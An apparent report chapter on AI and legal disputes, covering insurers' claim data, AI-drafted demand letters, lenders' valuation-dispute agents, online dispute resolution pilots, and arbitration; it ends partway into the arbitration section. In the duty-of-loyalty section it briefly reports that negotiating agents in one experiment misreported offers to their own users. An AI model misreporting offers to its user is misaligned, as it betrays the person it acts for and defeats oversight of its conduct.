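*Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) argues that legal technology will widen the gap, mainly because repeat players have data that nobody else can get. Most injury claims end in private settlements, and insurers keep records of thousands of them. Engstrom quotes the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell, who observed that anyone can look up the price of a ten-year-old car but not the going rate for a broken leg and three weeks of lost work.

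The driver's claim shows how much an insurer can save by having data on similar cases. Suppose claims like hers would bring $30,000 on average at trial, a trial costs each side $6,000, and settlements are usually $30,000. The insurer knows these figures, but claimants have to guess. A third think their claim is worth $20,000, a third $30,000 and a third $40,000, and each asks for that amount. The insurer pays the first two groups what they ask. It shows the third group its records of similar cases, and they come down to $30,000. The insurer therefore pays about $26,700 per claim on average, even though the claimants' guesses average $30,000.

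| Claimant's guess | Least she would accept | Payout if both sides know the usual figure | Payout if only the insurer knows |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 | $34,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Average | $24,000 | $30,000 | $26,667 |

The insurer saves $3,333 per claim, or about $33 million a year on 10,000 claims, without lying, by correcting only the mistakes that would cost it money. If the third group distrusts the records, the insurer can still settle with them for $34,000, less than the $36,000 it would expect to spend on a trial. Its average payout is then $28,000. A harder bargainer would offer the first group less than the $20,000 they ask for, since they would accept $14,000. Engstrom acknowledges that in some models an informed defendant shares its information to avoid a wasteful trial, but in this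 example the insurer shares it only with people who ask for too much.

Insurers were using such data long before generative AI. Allstate adopted Colossus, a program that values injury claims, in the 1990s, and most large American property and casualty insurers have since used it. Adjusters used to multiply the medical bills by two or three and then use their own judgment. With Colossus, the adjuster enters the injury, the treatment, the lost wages, who was at fault, and the names of the claimant's lawyer and doctor. The program calculates a severity score and converts it into a settlement range using each insurer's own settings. At some insurers, adjusters needed a supervisor's permission to offer more than the range allowed.

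A review for Allstate by the consulting firm McKinsey found that payouts fell by about 20 percent on claims that Colossus evaluated. Engstrom takes this figure from a book critical of insurers, and the reduction was not necessarily all unfair, since the software probably also reduced payments on exaggerated claims. There is testimony that some insurers skewed the results. A former Allstate manager said she was instructed to leave out jury awards and any settlement above $50,000 when she helped set up the Kentucky database. But New York regulators reported "no systemic underpayment" when they closed an investigation of Allstate in 2010, although the company agreed to pay $10 million in a settlement and to change how it used Colossus. Insurers do have a data advantage, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

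Newer tools go beyond price. Walmart, the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the software company LegalMation developed a system that drafts responses to lawsuits and predicts how a case will end and what it will cost. One input is the identity of the claimant's lawyer. Walmart can use such predictions to settle quickly with people who have strong claims and good lawyers, and to fight the rest.

An AI agent trained on public records cannot match this, because court judgments cover only the few cases that did not settle. It could do better if the company behind it recorded the result of every claim its agents handled. Injury lawyers already do something similar. Galanter had heard that they exchanged settlement figures often enough to give those figures "a kind of precedent value".

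### When anyone can send a lawyer's letter

The law professor David Hoffman expects cheap help for consumers to change how companies respond to threats. His paper *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire* describes a New York tenant named Svetlana, whose landlord raised her rent by $6 a month just after she complained about broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter and told it to "add more legalese". The letter cited the city's rent rules and called the increase retaliation, and the landlord fixed the machines.

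Lawyers' letters used to work because they were expensive. Suppose 100 tenants each want $600 back from the same company, and 10 of them would really sue. A lawyer's letter costs $300, so only those 10 and two bluffers send one. Being sued would cost the company $1,500 on average. Ignoring a letter therefore costs it $1,250 on average (10 ÷ 12 × $1,500), so it pays the $600. Once letters are free, all 100 tenants send one. Ignoring a letter then costs the company only $150 on average, so it ignores them all, and the 10 serious tenants have to prove that they would sue.

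Hoffman expects companies to look for proof that a chatbot can't supply, such as evidence that the tenant has complained to a regulator, hired a lawyer, gathered documents or turned up at a small-claims court. Whether a company pays also depends on how hard it is to sue. If AI made suing so easy that 50 of the 100 tenants would do it, ignoring a letter would cost the company $750 on average, and it would start paying again.

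There is good evidence that the same thing has happened in hiring. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. After applicants got an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 51 percent, and employers gave more weight to work history. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for demand letters. Shah and Levy found that settlements doubled among self-represented federal claimants, but this is not evidence against Hoffman's argument, because those people had already filed a lawsuit, which is one of the costlier signals he has in mind.

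He also expects companies to rewrite their contracts so that the grounds for refusing a claim are vaguer, because a chatbot is good at attacking a precise exclusion. Phrases such as "sudden and accidental" damage depend on facts the customer may not have. He expects the procedure to become stricter, with short notice periods, more required documents and duties to cooperate with an investigation. A homeowner with a burst pipe might then lose because she reported it on day 15 instead of day 14, and nobody would decide whether the damage was sudden. Courts sometimes excuse such mistakes, but usually for people who can afford a lawyer.

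This is a forecast, and Hoffman has no count of contracts that have changed. An agent should be quite good at meeting deadlines, and he thinks this help may be the largest concrete benefit consumers get from AI. Stricter terms would therefore hurt people without agents most. He worries that courts will come to assume everyone has AI help.

### Insurers, lenders and patients

Allstate is again the best-documented insurer. Kell (2025), in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI*, reports that all 14,000 of its claims staff used an AI writing tool, which helped remove jargon from the 50,000 messages they sent customers each day and add empathy to them. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) gives the number of staff as 15,000. Hoffman quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI was writing nearly all of the messages while staff only checked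 them. Tangermann's *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* says Allstate disputed that report.

AI doesn't decide what to pay in any of these accounts. Allstate's technology chief told Kell that people still made the decisions, though he expected AI to hold the conversation "at some point". The messages can still affect what customers do. A kinder refusal may be easier to understand, and may also leave fewer people angry enough to challenge it. Allstate tracks customers' experience, and a claimant would also want to know whether fewer people now dispute a refusal.

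Car lenders use AI agents to dispute insurers' valuations. When an insurer declares a financed car a total loss, it pays its own estimate of the car's value, and the lender is paid first from that money. Salient's *Flyn* describes an agent that disputes low valuations for lenders. The agent reads the file, chooses the most useful next step, carries it out, and checks the result. It also tracks legal and contractual deadlines and sends important steps to a person for approval. Salient's *$12M saved. 10M calls handled monthly. One platform* (2025) reports that payouts for the lender Westlake Financial rose by more than 25 percent on average. Salient reports a 30 percent increase for a second lender, American Credit Acceptance.

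Salient, which sells the product, advertises the increase over the insurer's first offer. A person who haggled would also have got more than the first offer, so the agent probably added less than the advertised increase. Even so, this figure is the closest thing to a field result for an AI agent that bargains over claims, and it comes from a repeat player.

The borrower gains only when her interests match the lender's. Suppose she owes $12,000 and the insurer offers $10,000. A 25 percent increase raises the offer to $12,500, which pays off the loan and leaves her $500, whereas without it she might still owe $2,000. But if she owes only $3,000, the first offer already repays the lender, so the lender has no reason to dispute it, even though the borrower gets the other $7,000 and might be owed more. Westlake also uses Salient's agents to collect debts, so the same borrower may have to negotiate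 against one.

In health insurance, the agents help individuals more directly. Hoffman cites Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, who said in a television interview that 73 million Americans on Affordable Care Act plans had claims denied in 2023. She said fewer than 1 percent appealed and most who appealed succeeded. The 73 million is almost certainly a count of claims, because far fewer people had such plans. The success rate is weaker evidence than insurers' filings would be, and it may overstate other people's chances because those with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

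Few patients appeal, so there is plenty of room for AI to help. On these figures, out of 1,000 denied claims, fewer than 10 are appealed and perhaps five are paid. If AI raised the number of appeals to 100 and only 30 percent succeeded, 30 would be paid. Some doctors now use ChatGPT to write appeals that are deliberately long and time-consuming to answer, and companies sell patients AI-written appeals for $40 or $50. Hoffman gives no success rate for these appeals. Oliva worries that insurers can use years of claims data to predict which patients will not appeal, or will not live long enough to finish an appeal, and deny their claims first.

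### The case that the weaker side gains most

AI gives people with no adviser help they would not otherwise have, while a company that already has lawyers gains a little. If an agent recovers $400 of a $600 deposit that a tenant would have written off, it matters little to her that the landlord's agent is better. Engstrom's pessimism also dates from before good chatbots were widely available.

The premise that individuals face experienced companies without expert help is only partly true of injury claims. Rosanes (2026), in *Attorneys enter auto claims within days, not weeks*, reports an Insurance Research Council survey in which nearly half of claimants contacted a lawyer within days of the accident. The premise is more plausible for disputes over deposits, refunds and denied medical bills, where a lawyer's fee can easily exceed the claim.

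Insurers complain that claimants are winning. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that claimants' lawyers are buying data and AI tools and getting more money. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) says AI helps these lawyers find the cases most likely to bring large awards. This could weaken an old advantage of insurers. In 2005 the median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000, according to Engstrom, which left a lawyer on a one-third fee roughly $5,500. Few lawyers would prepare a trial for that, and insurers knew it. If AI halves the preparation time, more of those trials become worthwhile, and low offers become riskier for insurers.

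Payouts have risen. Jergler (2026), in *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts*, reports that insurers are paying more for injuries than for damaged vehicles for the first time, and asks whether AI is to blame. But Recamara (2026), in *US auto injury claim costs outpaced medical inflation for five years straight*, reports an increase that must have started by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI may have added to the increase without having started it. Recamara's figures come from a dataset of 7.4 million claims, which shows how much information the industry can pool.

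The claimants in these reports have lawyers, and a firm that handles hundreds of crashes a year is also a repeat player. For people without lawyers, the best evidence is still Shah and Levy's federal data. They lose a smaller share of cases than before but still hardly ever win, and without settlement amounts, nobody can say whether they are better off. The experiments with unequal models suggest that a weak agent gets worse terms than a strong one, but a weak agent could still be much better than none. It is therefore reasonable to claim that AI helps the weaker side most in small disputes that people used to abandon, but this is unproven for larger ones.

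### Remedies

Governments could pay for agents that anyone can use. Engstrom thinks this could work for searching documents but doubts that courts could offer forecasts, because judges would fear seeming to prejudge cases and courts lack settlement data. The Mexican labor court that gave parties free predictions is a counterexample, since it could make useful ones for disputes that had reached it, and settlements there nearly doubled. An American court would know much less, because about half of the country's injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit. A public agent without settlement data could still explain the rules, keep track of deadlines and draft an appeal, which is the help that people without advisers most often lack.

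Disclosure would supply the missing prices. Yeazell proposed public databases recording what each claimant sought, where they filed suit and how much they settled for. Engstrom considers this unrealistic, because many claims never reach court, and when a filed case settles, the court record often shows only a dismissal. Those obstacles matter less if companies have to disclose the data themselves. Hoffman suggests making large landlords hand over their records of claims and deductions, either in lawsuits or to regulators, and a legislature could require the same of insurers. In the example of the injured driver, publishing the usual $30,000 would be worth $10,000 to each claimant who had guessed too low. But published figures can also entrench low payouts. If an insurer had already pushed settlements down to $24,000, every agent would take $24,000 as normal. The data would therefore need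 to include jury awards and the facts of each injury, with names removed.

A duty of loyalty would require an agent to put its user's interests ahead of those of the company that supplies it. Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, reports that Allstate plans to launch a personal AI agent in early 2027 to handle transactions and advise people on the cover they need. If the agent also advised customers on claims, it would help them bargain with Allstate. A loyal agent would have to tell a customer when Allstate's offer was low, or refer her to someone independent. The duty would also have to cover less obvious conflicts, such as a claims service that earns more by settling quickly than by getting customers a good settlement.

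So far, the case for this remedy rests more on principle than on results. A customer can't see whether her agent held back, and the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes misreported offers to their own users. Enforcement would require stored records of each side's offers and of what the agent told its user, and tests in which an auditor gives the agent claims of known value. Even a loyal agent would not know the usual payout unless someone disclosed it.

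Easier access to small-claims courts would make threats to sue believable again. A tenant with a 70 percent chance of recovering $600 can expect $420 on average. If filing costs $75 and attending the hearing costs her two days' pay, or $400, she won't sue, and the company can ignore her letter. If the fee were $30 and the hearing were held by video in the evening, she would sue. Hoffman wants simpler small-claims procedures, more money for state insurance regulators and a standard complaint form, so that agencies can use the large number of AI-written complaints to spot companies that mistreat many people.

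Companies can use cheap courts too. In two Florida counties in Galanter's data, businesses and government bodies brought 85 percent of small claims, mostly against individuals. Engstrom cites an estimate that debt collection suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up a quarter of American civil cases. If filing became easier for everyone, debt collectors with AI agents might gain more than tenants. But companies need not dominate small-claims courts. In Boston's, individuals suing businesses or professionals brought 36 percent of cases. A court could set a higher fee per case for a company that files 5,000 claims a year than for a tenant who files one.

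## Online dispute resolution by platforms and courts

Online dispute resolution (ODR) made it easy to complain and bargain long before language models could draft letters. The evidence on ODR comes from real disputes, unlike the evidence from most experiments with AI agents. It also bears on the worry that debt collectors would gain more than tenants from an easier small-claims process, because Utah tried such a process in a court where payday lenders bring most of the cases.

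### How blind bidding works

In blind bidding, each side enters amounts on a website that compares them without showing either side the other's figures. Suppose an insurer and a claimant agree to three rounds with a 20 percent tolerance. They settle at the midpoint in the first round where the offer is at least 80 percent of the demand.

| Round | Insurer's offer | Claimant's demand | Lowest offer that would settle | Result |
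|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $9,600 | No deal |
| 2 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | No deal |
| 3 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $7,200 | Settled at $8,500 |

The insurer started at $6,000 and the claimant at $12,000, but neither ever learns the other's starting figure. If the third round had also failed, both could have gone back to ordinary bargaining without revealing how far they would move.

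Cybersettle was an early company in this business. Such services usually sold to insurers, claims administrators and lawyers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Cybersettle's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* on Google Patents, sets out rules much like those in the example. The insurer enters up to three offers, and the claimant's lawyer is then invited to enter the same number of demands, typically within 30 days. The lawyer must agree beforehand that any settlement will be binding. The software deletes the bids from a failed round. If an offer is higher than the demand, the claimant gets only what she demanded.

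The tolerance can vary by insurer, and small changes to it can affect when a case settles and for how much. In one version described in the patent, a case settles if the offer is at least 70 percent of the demand or within $5,000 of it. Under that rule, a case with the bids in the table would settle in round two, by coincidence also at $8,500. With a dollar limit of $10,000, which the patent also mentions, it would settle in round one at $9,000.

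The software receives no information about the facts, the law or the injury, so it would settle a sound claim and a baseless one for the same amount if the bids were the same. The patent does provide for a database of past settlements, sorted by court, insurer or place, that both sides could consult before bidding. This could have shown claimants some of the settlement amounts that insurers normally keep private.

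Smartsettle, another bidding service, lets the parties revise their bids as often as they like by moving flags along a slider. Its algorithms learn each side's tactics and priorities and nudge them toward a deal. The Law Gazette reports that one of Smartsettle's tools, SmartsettleONE, settled an English court claim for about £2,000 in unpaid course fees within an hour of first use. The claim had already been through three months in the court process and a failed telephone mediation. The account comes from the mediator who ran the session, and one success is weak evidence of how often the tool works.

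### Why bidders shade their bids

Shading a bid means offering less, or demanding more, than one's real limit. In the third round of the example, the insurer could have offered $7,200 instead of $8,000. That is exactly 80 percent of the $9,000 demand, so the case would have settled at $8,100 and the insurer would have saved $400. The claimant could likewise have demanded $10,000 and received $9,000. But if both had shaded their bids this way, the offer would have been only 72 percent of the demand and the case would not have settled.

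Some shading is self-protection. The patent describes a calculator that shows an insurer how much a bid could cost it. With the 70 percent rule, an offer of $70,000 can meet a demand of $100,000, and the insurer then pays $85,000. An insurer that can't go above $70,000 should therefore offer no more than about $57,650. A claimant who needs at least $70,000 should similarly demand about $82,350. Those bids are just close enough to settle at $70,000. If both sides had bid their true limit of $70,000, they would have reached the same deal with no tolerance, so the tolerance only offsets the shading it caused. If either side shades slightly more to get a better price, they don't settle.

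Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested this on 160 students in Lyon, who bargained for money as buyers and sellers over 40 rounds. Each student knew only their own limit. In half the sessions, a deal required the buyer to offer at least as much as the seller demanded, and the price was the seller's demand. Buyers, who stood for defendants, had no reason to offer less than their limits, because their offers affected whether there was a deal but not the price. On average, they offered only 5 or 6 percent less.

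The other sessions had a 30 percent tolerance, which Gabuthy and Marchand describe as the usual setting among commercial providers. When the limits the students could draw made a deal possible in about 94 percent of rounds, buyers now offered 27 percent less than their limits. Sellers demanded far more than their limits with or without the tolerance. Each pair's combined earnings fell from 37.6 to 32.7 points a round. When a deal was possible in only about 72 percent of rounds, buyers made offers closer to their limits, perhaps because they took the risk of failure more seriously. Combined earnings in that version were 22.1 points with or without the tolerance, but the tolerance shifted about 2.5 points from buyers to sellers.

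Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand (2008) published a journal version under the same title with the same main result, that the settlement rule discourages honest bids and does not produce more agreements. In the 2004 experiment, both sides received nothing if they failed to agree, whereas a real insurer and claimant would face the cost of a trial, which should make them more careful.

Newer systems use an algorithm to guess what each side could really accept and propose a compromise. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment on this with a planned 3,200 participants, who divided 100 points and could reject the system's recommendation. According to an update to the registration, bids did not differ significantly between the algorithmic version and a plain one. People may therefore shade their bids less in response to an algorithm than they did in response to the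 Lyon tolerance, although the registration gives no agreement rates.

When money is the only issue, better software cannot remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* (Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt, 2026) notes that with two issues, such as the sum and the date of payment, a procedure can, under restrictive conditions, secure every worthwhile deal and give nobody a reason to misstate what they would accept.

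### eBay, PayPal and control of the payment

The disputes on eBay and PayPal are mostly about purchases. When a buyer reports a problem, such as headphones that do not work, an online form first asks whether the item never arrived or was not as described, because the two complaints need different evidence. A tracking number can answer a claim of non-delivery, while a photograph may help with a claim about a fault.

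In the structured negotiation that follows, the buyer says what she wants, such as a refund or a replacement, and the seller has to respond by a deadline. If they can't agree, she can ask the platform to decide, and it either orders a refund or closes the case. Sue Prince writes in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* (*Solicitors Journal*) that eBay's system drew on mediation at first and later became more automated.

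Through ODR, online retailers resolve over 60 million disputes annually, 90 percent of them without a mediator or judge, according to the National Center for State Courts' *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020). That is almost five times the number of civil cases filed in all American state courts in 2023. However, few of those disputes can have come from court caseloads, because many people see little sense in going to court over less than $500, as *Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* (2023) points out.

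The 90 percent figure also does not separate buyers who got a refund from buyers who stopped replying. The law professor Amy Schmitz calls the usual way of handling complaints a "Squeaky Wheel System", in which companies help the customers who have the time and confidence to keep pushing. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *New Article from Amy J. Schmitz*, she thinks well-designed ODR can bring remedies to more people, but warns that a quick automated process will lose legitimacy if users cannot explain their situation. For example, a buyer whose headphones work but are probably counterfeit may find that neither box on the form describes the problem.

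A platform can enforce its decisions because it controls the money. It can hold an $80 payment while the dispute is open, or take the sum from the seller's balance, and return it to the buyer. If a court ruled for the buyer, she would only get a judgment, and she might have to pay more fees to collect on it. If the seller were abroad, she would also have to work out which country's courts to use. The platform avoids that question because both parties have accounts with it. It can also close the seller's account, and bad ratings give the seller another reason to cooperate.

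This power normally extends only to the purchase price. If the headphones' charger set fire to a $2,000 table, the platform could return the $80 but would not be holding $2,000 of the seller's money to pay for the table. The tenant with the stained carpet has the opposite problem, because her landlord holds the deposit and gains by waiting. If a neutral company held the $1,500 instead, the landlord would have to justify keeping $900 of it. The company would still have to decide who stained the carpet, and the losing side could usually sue anyway.

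### British Columbia's online tribunal

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) is a public body that decides small claims of up to $5,000, disputes between owners of flats in the same building, some claims about car accidents and a few other matters. People start with the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that asks questions and gives legal information and template letters. In the year to March 2025, they used it 35,146 times, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal takes this to suggest that many people solved the problem themselves, but some may have learned that they had no case or decided that a claim was not worth the effort.

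After one party files a claim and the other responds, they can negotiate on a confidential online platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree, and the tribunal can turn their agreement into an enforceable order. If they still disagree, a tribunal member decides the case, usually on written evidence and arguments. Courts can enforce that decision as they would their own orders. More than 99 percent of participants used the online service, though they could also use the post, the telephone or a government office.

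Of the 4,715 small claims the tribunal closed that year, 47 percent ended by agreement or withdrawal, 23 percent in a final decision, and 22 percent in a default or non-compliance decision, which usually means the other side never responded. The rest fell outside the tribunal's powers or ended for similar reasons. Defaults and non-compliance made up 39 percent of outcomes in 2018/19, so participation seems to have improved a great deal. Among flat owners, the rate of default and non-compliance was only 4 percent, perhaps because neighbours are easier to reach and have more reason to answer.

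The 47 percent combines recorded agreements with withdrawals, so it is not a settlement rate. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's statistics for one month in 2026 list them separately. Of 548 small claims closed, 22 ended in a recorded agreement and 232 were withdrawn. Many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, so the settlement rate that month was between 4 and 46 percent. Default and non-compliance decisions made up 35 percent of the month's closures. One month may be unusual, but if that level lasted, most of the improvement since 2018/19 would be gone.

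Some people who default do not know about the claim against them. The tribunal considered 83 requests to cancel default or non-compliance decisions in 2024/25 and granted 73, generally because the person had not received the notice.

The tribunal has also become slower. Its average dispute took 150 days in 2022/23, 208 in 2023/24 and 277 in 2024/25. New claims of all types grew by 66 percent in three years, and the staff budget did not keep pace. Changes to the province's accident law brought in many injury claims, so easy, inexpensive access does not explain all of that growth, but small claims alone rose by 37 percent.

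The Civil Resolution Tribunal describes participant satisfaction as high except on speed. It received 487 completed surveys from about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4 percent, and its *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had 28 responses. These are too few to establish what the typical participant thinks, especially one who lost.

### Utah's small-claims pilot

Utah began its ODR pilot in September 2018. Its goals included fewer defaults, more settlements, and an equal burden on first-time and repeat parties, according to the ADR Institute of Canada. Under a standing order, the Utah Supreme Court included every small claim filed in the participating courts. Defendants had 14 days after receiving the summons to create an online account or opt out. The two sides could then negotiate by chat with help from a neutral facilitator. A defendant who did nothing could lose by default without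 getting a hearing date.

In West Valley City, the first court to join Utah's online program, the share of cases ending in default rose from 43 to 59 percent. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) compared two years of cases before the court joined with almost two and a half years after. At the old rate, there would have been 603 fewer default judgments. Almost all of the increase came from cases brought by businesses, where the default rate rose from 46 to 62 percent, while the rate in cases brought by individuals stayed at about one in five. Five payday lenders filed 83 percent of the court's cases.

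One borrower, Samantha Thompson, owed $671.42 in principal and interest. Her summons first mentioned ODR in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a case-sensitive, 55-character web address. She missed it, and the court entered judgment for the debt and another $324 in court fees and ordered the lender to take the money from her wages. She did not deny owing the money, but she wanted to negotiate a payment plan. The lender's owner told The Markup that ODR was better for borrowers because they could negotiate during a lunch break and some got plans of $10 a month. Even so, defaults in that lender's cases rose from 49 to 65 percent.

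Other figures are more favourable. In Orem, the only other court with enough data to compare, defaults fell from 51 to 46 percent. According to Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*, Deno Himonas, the Utah justice who led the project, reported that defaults fell from 71 to 54 percent in preliminary figures and that defendants' participation rose from 14 to 25 percent. His default rate under ODR is close to The Markup's 59 percent for West Valley City. The two differ mainly on the rate before ODR, 71 percent against 43, possibly because they counted different cases. The Markup's data deserve more weight because they are public and cover a longer period, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the pandemic.

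The National Center for State Courts evaluated the pilot and found that most cases ended five weeks sooner on average and that those not resolved online needed fewer hearings. People often signed on outside court hours. But a system that enters default when a defendant does not respond within 14 days will also shorten the average case, so faster cases alone do not show that Utah's defendants were better off.

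Poor design probably caused some of the defaults. Butler, Mauet and colleagues tested the system for the Utah courts in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (2020). According to The Markup, they found that typical users had great difficulty getting from the summons to the website. They recommended a shorter address, a code people could scan with a phone, and more prominent instructions. Officials took a year and a half to make the first two changes, and the new summons still did not mention ODR until page three. The pilot's evaluators also advised the courts to use the findings before taking the system statewide, according to the State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*.

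### A Texas court with few users

A court in Collin County, Texas, instead introduced ODR after the defendant had answered the claim. This protected people like Thompson, because ignoring the platform did not mean losing the case. But the platform could do almost nothing about defaults, because most people who default never answer.

Shestowsky and Shack (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases*, followed the court's cases for a year:

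| Stage | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Debt and small claims filed | 2,148 |
| Defendant answered | 698 |
| Court put the case on the platform | 341 |
| At least one side used the platform | 170 |
| Both sides used it | 81 |

The court told the parties that they had to use ODR, but many apparently never heard of it. The court lacked email addresses for many of them, and only one of the ten people who answered a survey question remembered receiving any information. None of those surveyed had used the platform, so Shestowsky and Shack could not measure users' satisfaction.

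Of the cases in which both sides took part, 73 percent ended before trial, a rate similar to that for cases that did not use ODR. Users did value access outside court hours, since 72 percent of platform activity took place when the court was closed. The county paid for the software by adding $5 to the filing fee for most civil cases. This raised up to $137,590 during the pilot, or about $1,700 for each case in which both sides used the platform, although the county had planned to extend it to all its civil courts.

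### Compulsory mediation and voluntary platforms

In response to low participation, English courts have since 2024 required the parties to most defended money claims of up to £10,000 to attend a free telephone mediation session, though they do not have to settle. Prince notes that the Court of Appeal established more generally in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* that courts may order parties to try alternatives to a trial.

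It is too early to credit the mediation scheme with much. In July to September 2025, the typical small claim that went to trial took 39 weeks to reach it, 5.9 weeks less than a year earlier, according to *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*. But waiting times also fell by 5.1 weeks for larger claims, which the scheme does not cover. The percentage fall was greater for small claims (13 percent against 8), so mediation may have helped somewhat. Mediation cannot help when nobody defends the claim, and 94 percent of the 331,000 judgments in that quarter were by default.

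The European Union's platform for consumer disputes passed complaints on to traders, who were free to ignore them, and most did. Unlike eBay, it did not hold the buyer's payment and could not close a seller's account. The EU shut it down in July 2025. The Dutch Rechtwijzer, a website that helped separating couples work out an agreement, closed in 2017 because it could not cover its costs.

Law360 reports that the American Arbitration Association and the National Center for State Courts have made an AI tool for court diversion available across the United States. Diversion steers a dispute toward another resolution before it takes up a judge's time. Bridget McCormack, the association's head, told Law360 that ODR is known to lead to "far more resolutions of cases". The Texas results do not support that, and the extra resolutions in West Valley City, Utah, included hundreds of defaults. Law360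 gives no results for the new tool. A useful evaluation would count defaults and settlements separately and report how many people the court invited and how many took part.

### Why the success rates are hard to read

Half of the Utah cases in which the defendant registered ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. Only 36 percent of defendants registered, so these settlements and dismissals made up about 18 percent of all cases. The defendants who registered may also have been the most willing to settle.

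Suppose a court has 400 easy cases, of which 80 percent would settle anyway, and 600 hard ones, of which 20 percent would. If 200 of the easy cases go online and the platform changes nothing, 80 percent of the online cases will settle, compared with 35 percent of all the others, and the platform will seem to have more than doubled the settlement rate. A court could avoid this error by offering ODR to cases at random and comparing everyone who got the offer, whether or not they took it up, with everyone who did not. Sadka and colleagues randomised in this way in their Mexican labour court, which is a good reason to trust their result more than most figures about ODR.

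Shestowsky and Shack think ODR would probably resolve cases as well as in-person mediation if more people used it. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people who ignored the platform would behave like those who chose it.

*Using ODR Platforms to Level the Playing Field* argues that critics of ODR compare the best of courts with the worst of ODR. Ordinary small-claims courts are confusing and expensive to attend, and many people never turn up. The chapter cites evidence that default rates "plummet" under ODR, and that online hearings in traffic cases have smaller differences between racial and age groups. Traffic cases suit ODR because the driver usually wants to explain something and the opponent is the government. The argument is weaker for debt cases, where the claimant may benefit if the defendant doesn't respond. The chapter also describes ODR as almost always optional, but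 in Utah it was optional only for defendants who knew about it in time to opt out.

Fairness is harder to measure than participation. Many people who don't answer a debt claim do owe the money, so a default may be correct. A borrower may also agree to an unfair settlement without knowing that the debt is too old to enforce. The rates reported for these systems don't show whether a $400 settlement was close to what a judge would have ordered. Researchers could ask judges to assess a sample of settled and defaulted files without telling them the outcome, and check later whether the losing side paid.

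On present evidence, ODR makes it easier for willing people to take part in a dispute, and a platform that controls the payment can resolve enormous numbers of small purchase disputes. There is little good evidence that ODR makes people in court cases more likely to settle. It can make matters worse for someone who doesn't know the system exists.

### A public decision from an online tribunal

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the CRT, a Canadian tribunal, held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. The case began as an ordinary small claim over a few hundred dollars. The parties dealt with the tribunal online, as nearly all its users do, but a tribunal member wrote public reasons for the decision, including why the airline's argument about its chatbot failed. Lawyers in other countries now use the decision to advise companies that deploy AI agents.

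The designers of a dispute process have to decide separately whether it is online and whether other people can learn from its result. If Moffatt had accepted a refund on the tribunal's negotiation platform, the talks would have remained confidential, and other passengers would probably never have heard of the airline's argument. eBay also makes refund decisions online and keeps them private. Offline, the tenant and her landlord can reach a private settlement on paper, while a traditional court gives public judgments.

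The CRT publishes its final decisions on its own website and on CanLII, a free legal database, except for most of those about intimate images. It does not publish default decisions or settlements it turns into orders. It made 1,598 final decisions in 2024/25, up from 1,259 two years earlier. Almost a quarter of its small claims end in such a decision, a far larger share than reaches trial in American federal courts. The comparison is rough, because a CRT decision on written evidence takes much less work than a trial. But many claims under $5,000 would not have been worth hiring a lawyer to take before a judge, so this online system has probably increased the number of disputes that a public body decides.

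The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, but disputes about its powers can lead to binding precedents. In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that airline passengers can bring contractual claims for standard flight-disruption compensation before the CRT, and that they may assign those claims to somebody else (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). A company can therefore collect small claims from hundreds of passengers and bring them itself, so the airline would face a repeat player.

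## Arbitration with an AI decision-maker

British Columbia's tribunal can decide a passenger's claim against an airline because a statute gives it that power. An arbitrator's power comes from a contract, which the parties have usually accepted long before any dispute arises. Two building firms may negotiate their arbitration clause line by line, while a customer opening a bank account may accept one without reading it. These clauses take disputes out of court more completely than bargaining does, because a party bound by one generally cannot sue, while a party who is offered a settlement can reject it and sue.

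### How little a court can review

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act makes a written arbitration clause as enforceable as any other contract term. If a customer who agreed to such a clause sues, the company can ask the court to halt the lawsuit and send her to arbitration. The arbitrator's decision is called an award. The winner can ask a court to confirm it, which turns it into a judgment that the court will enforce.

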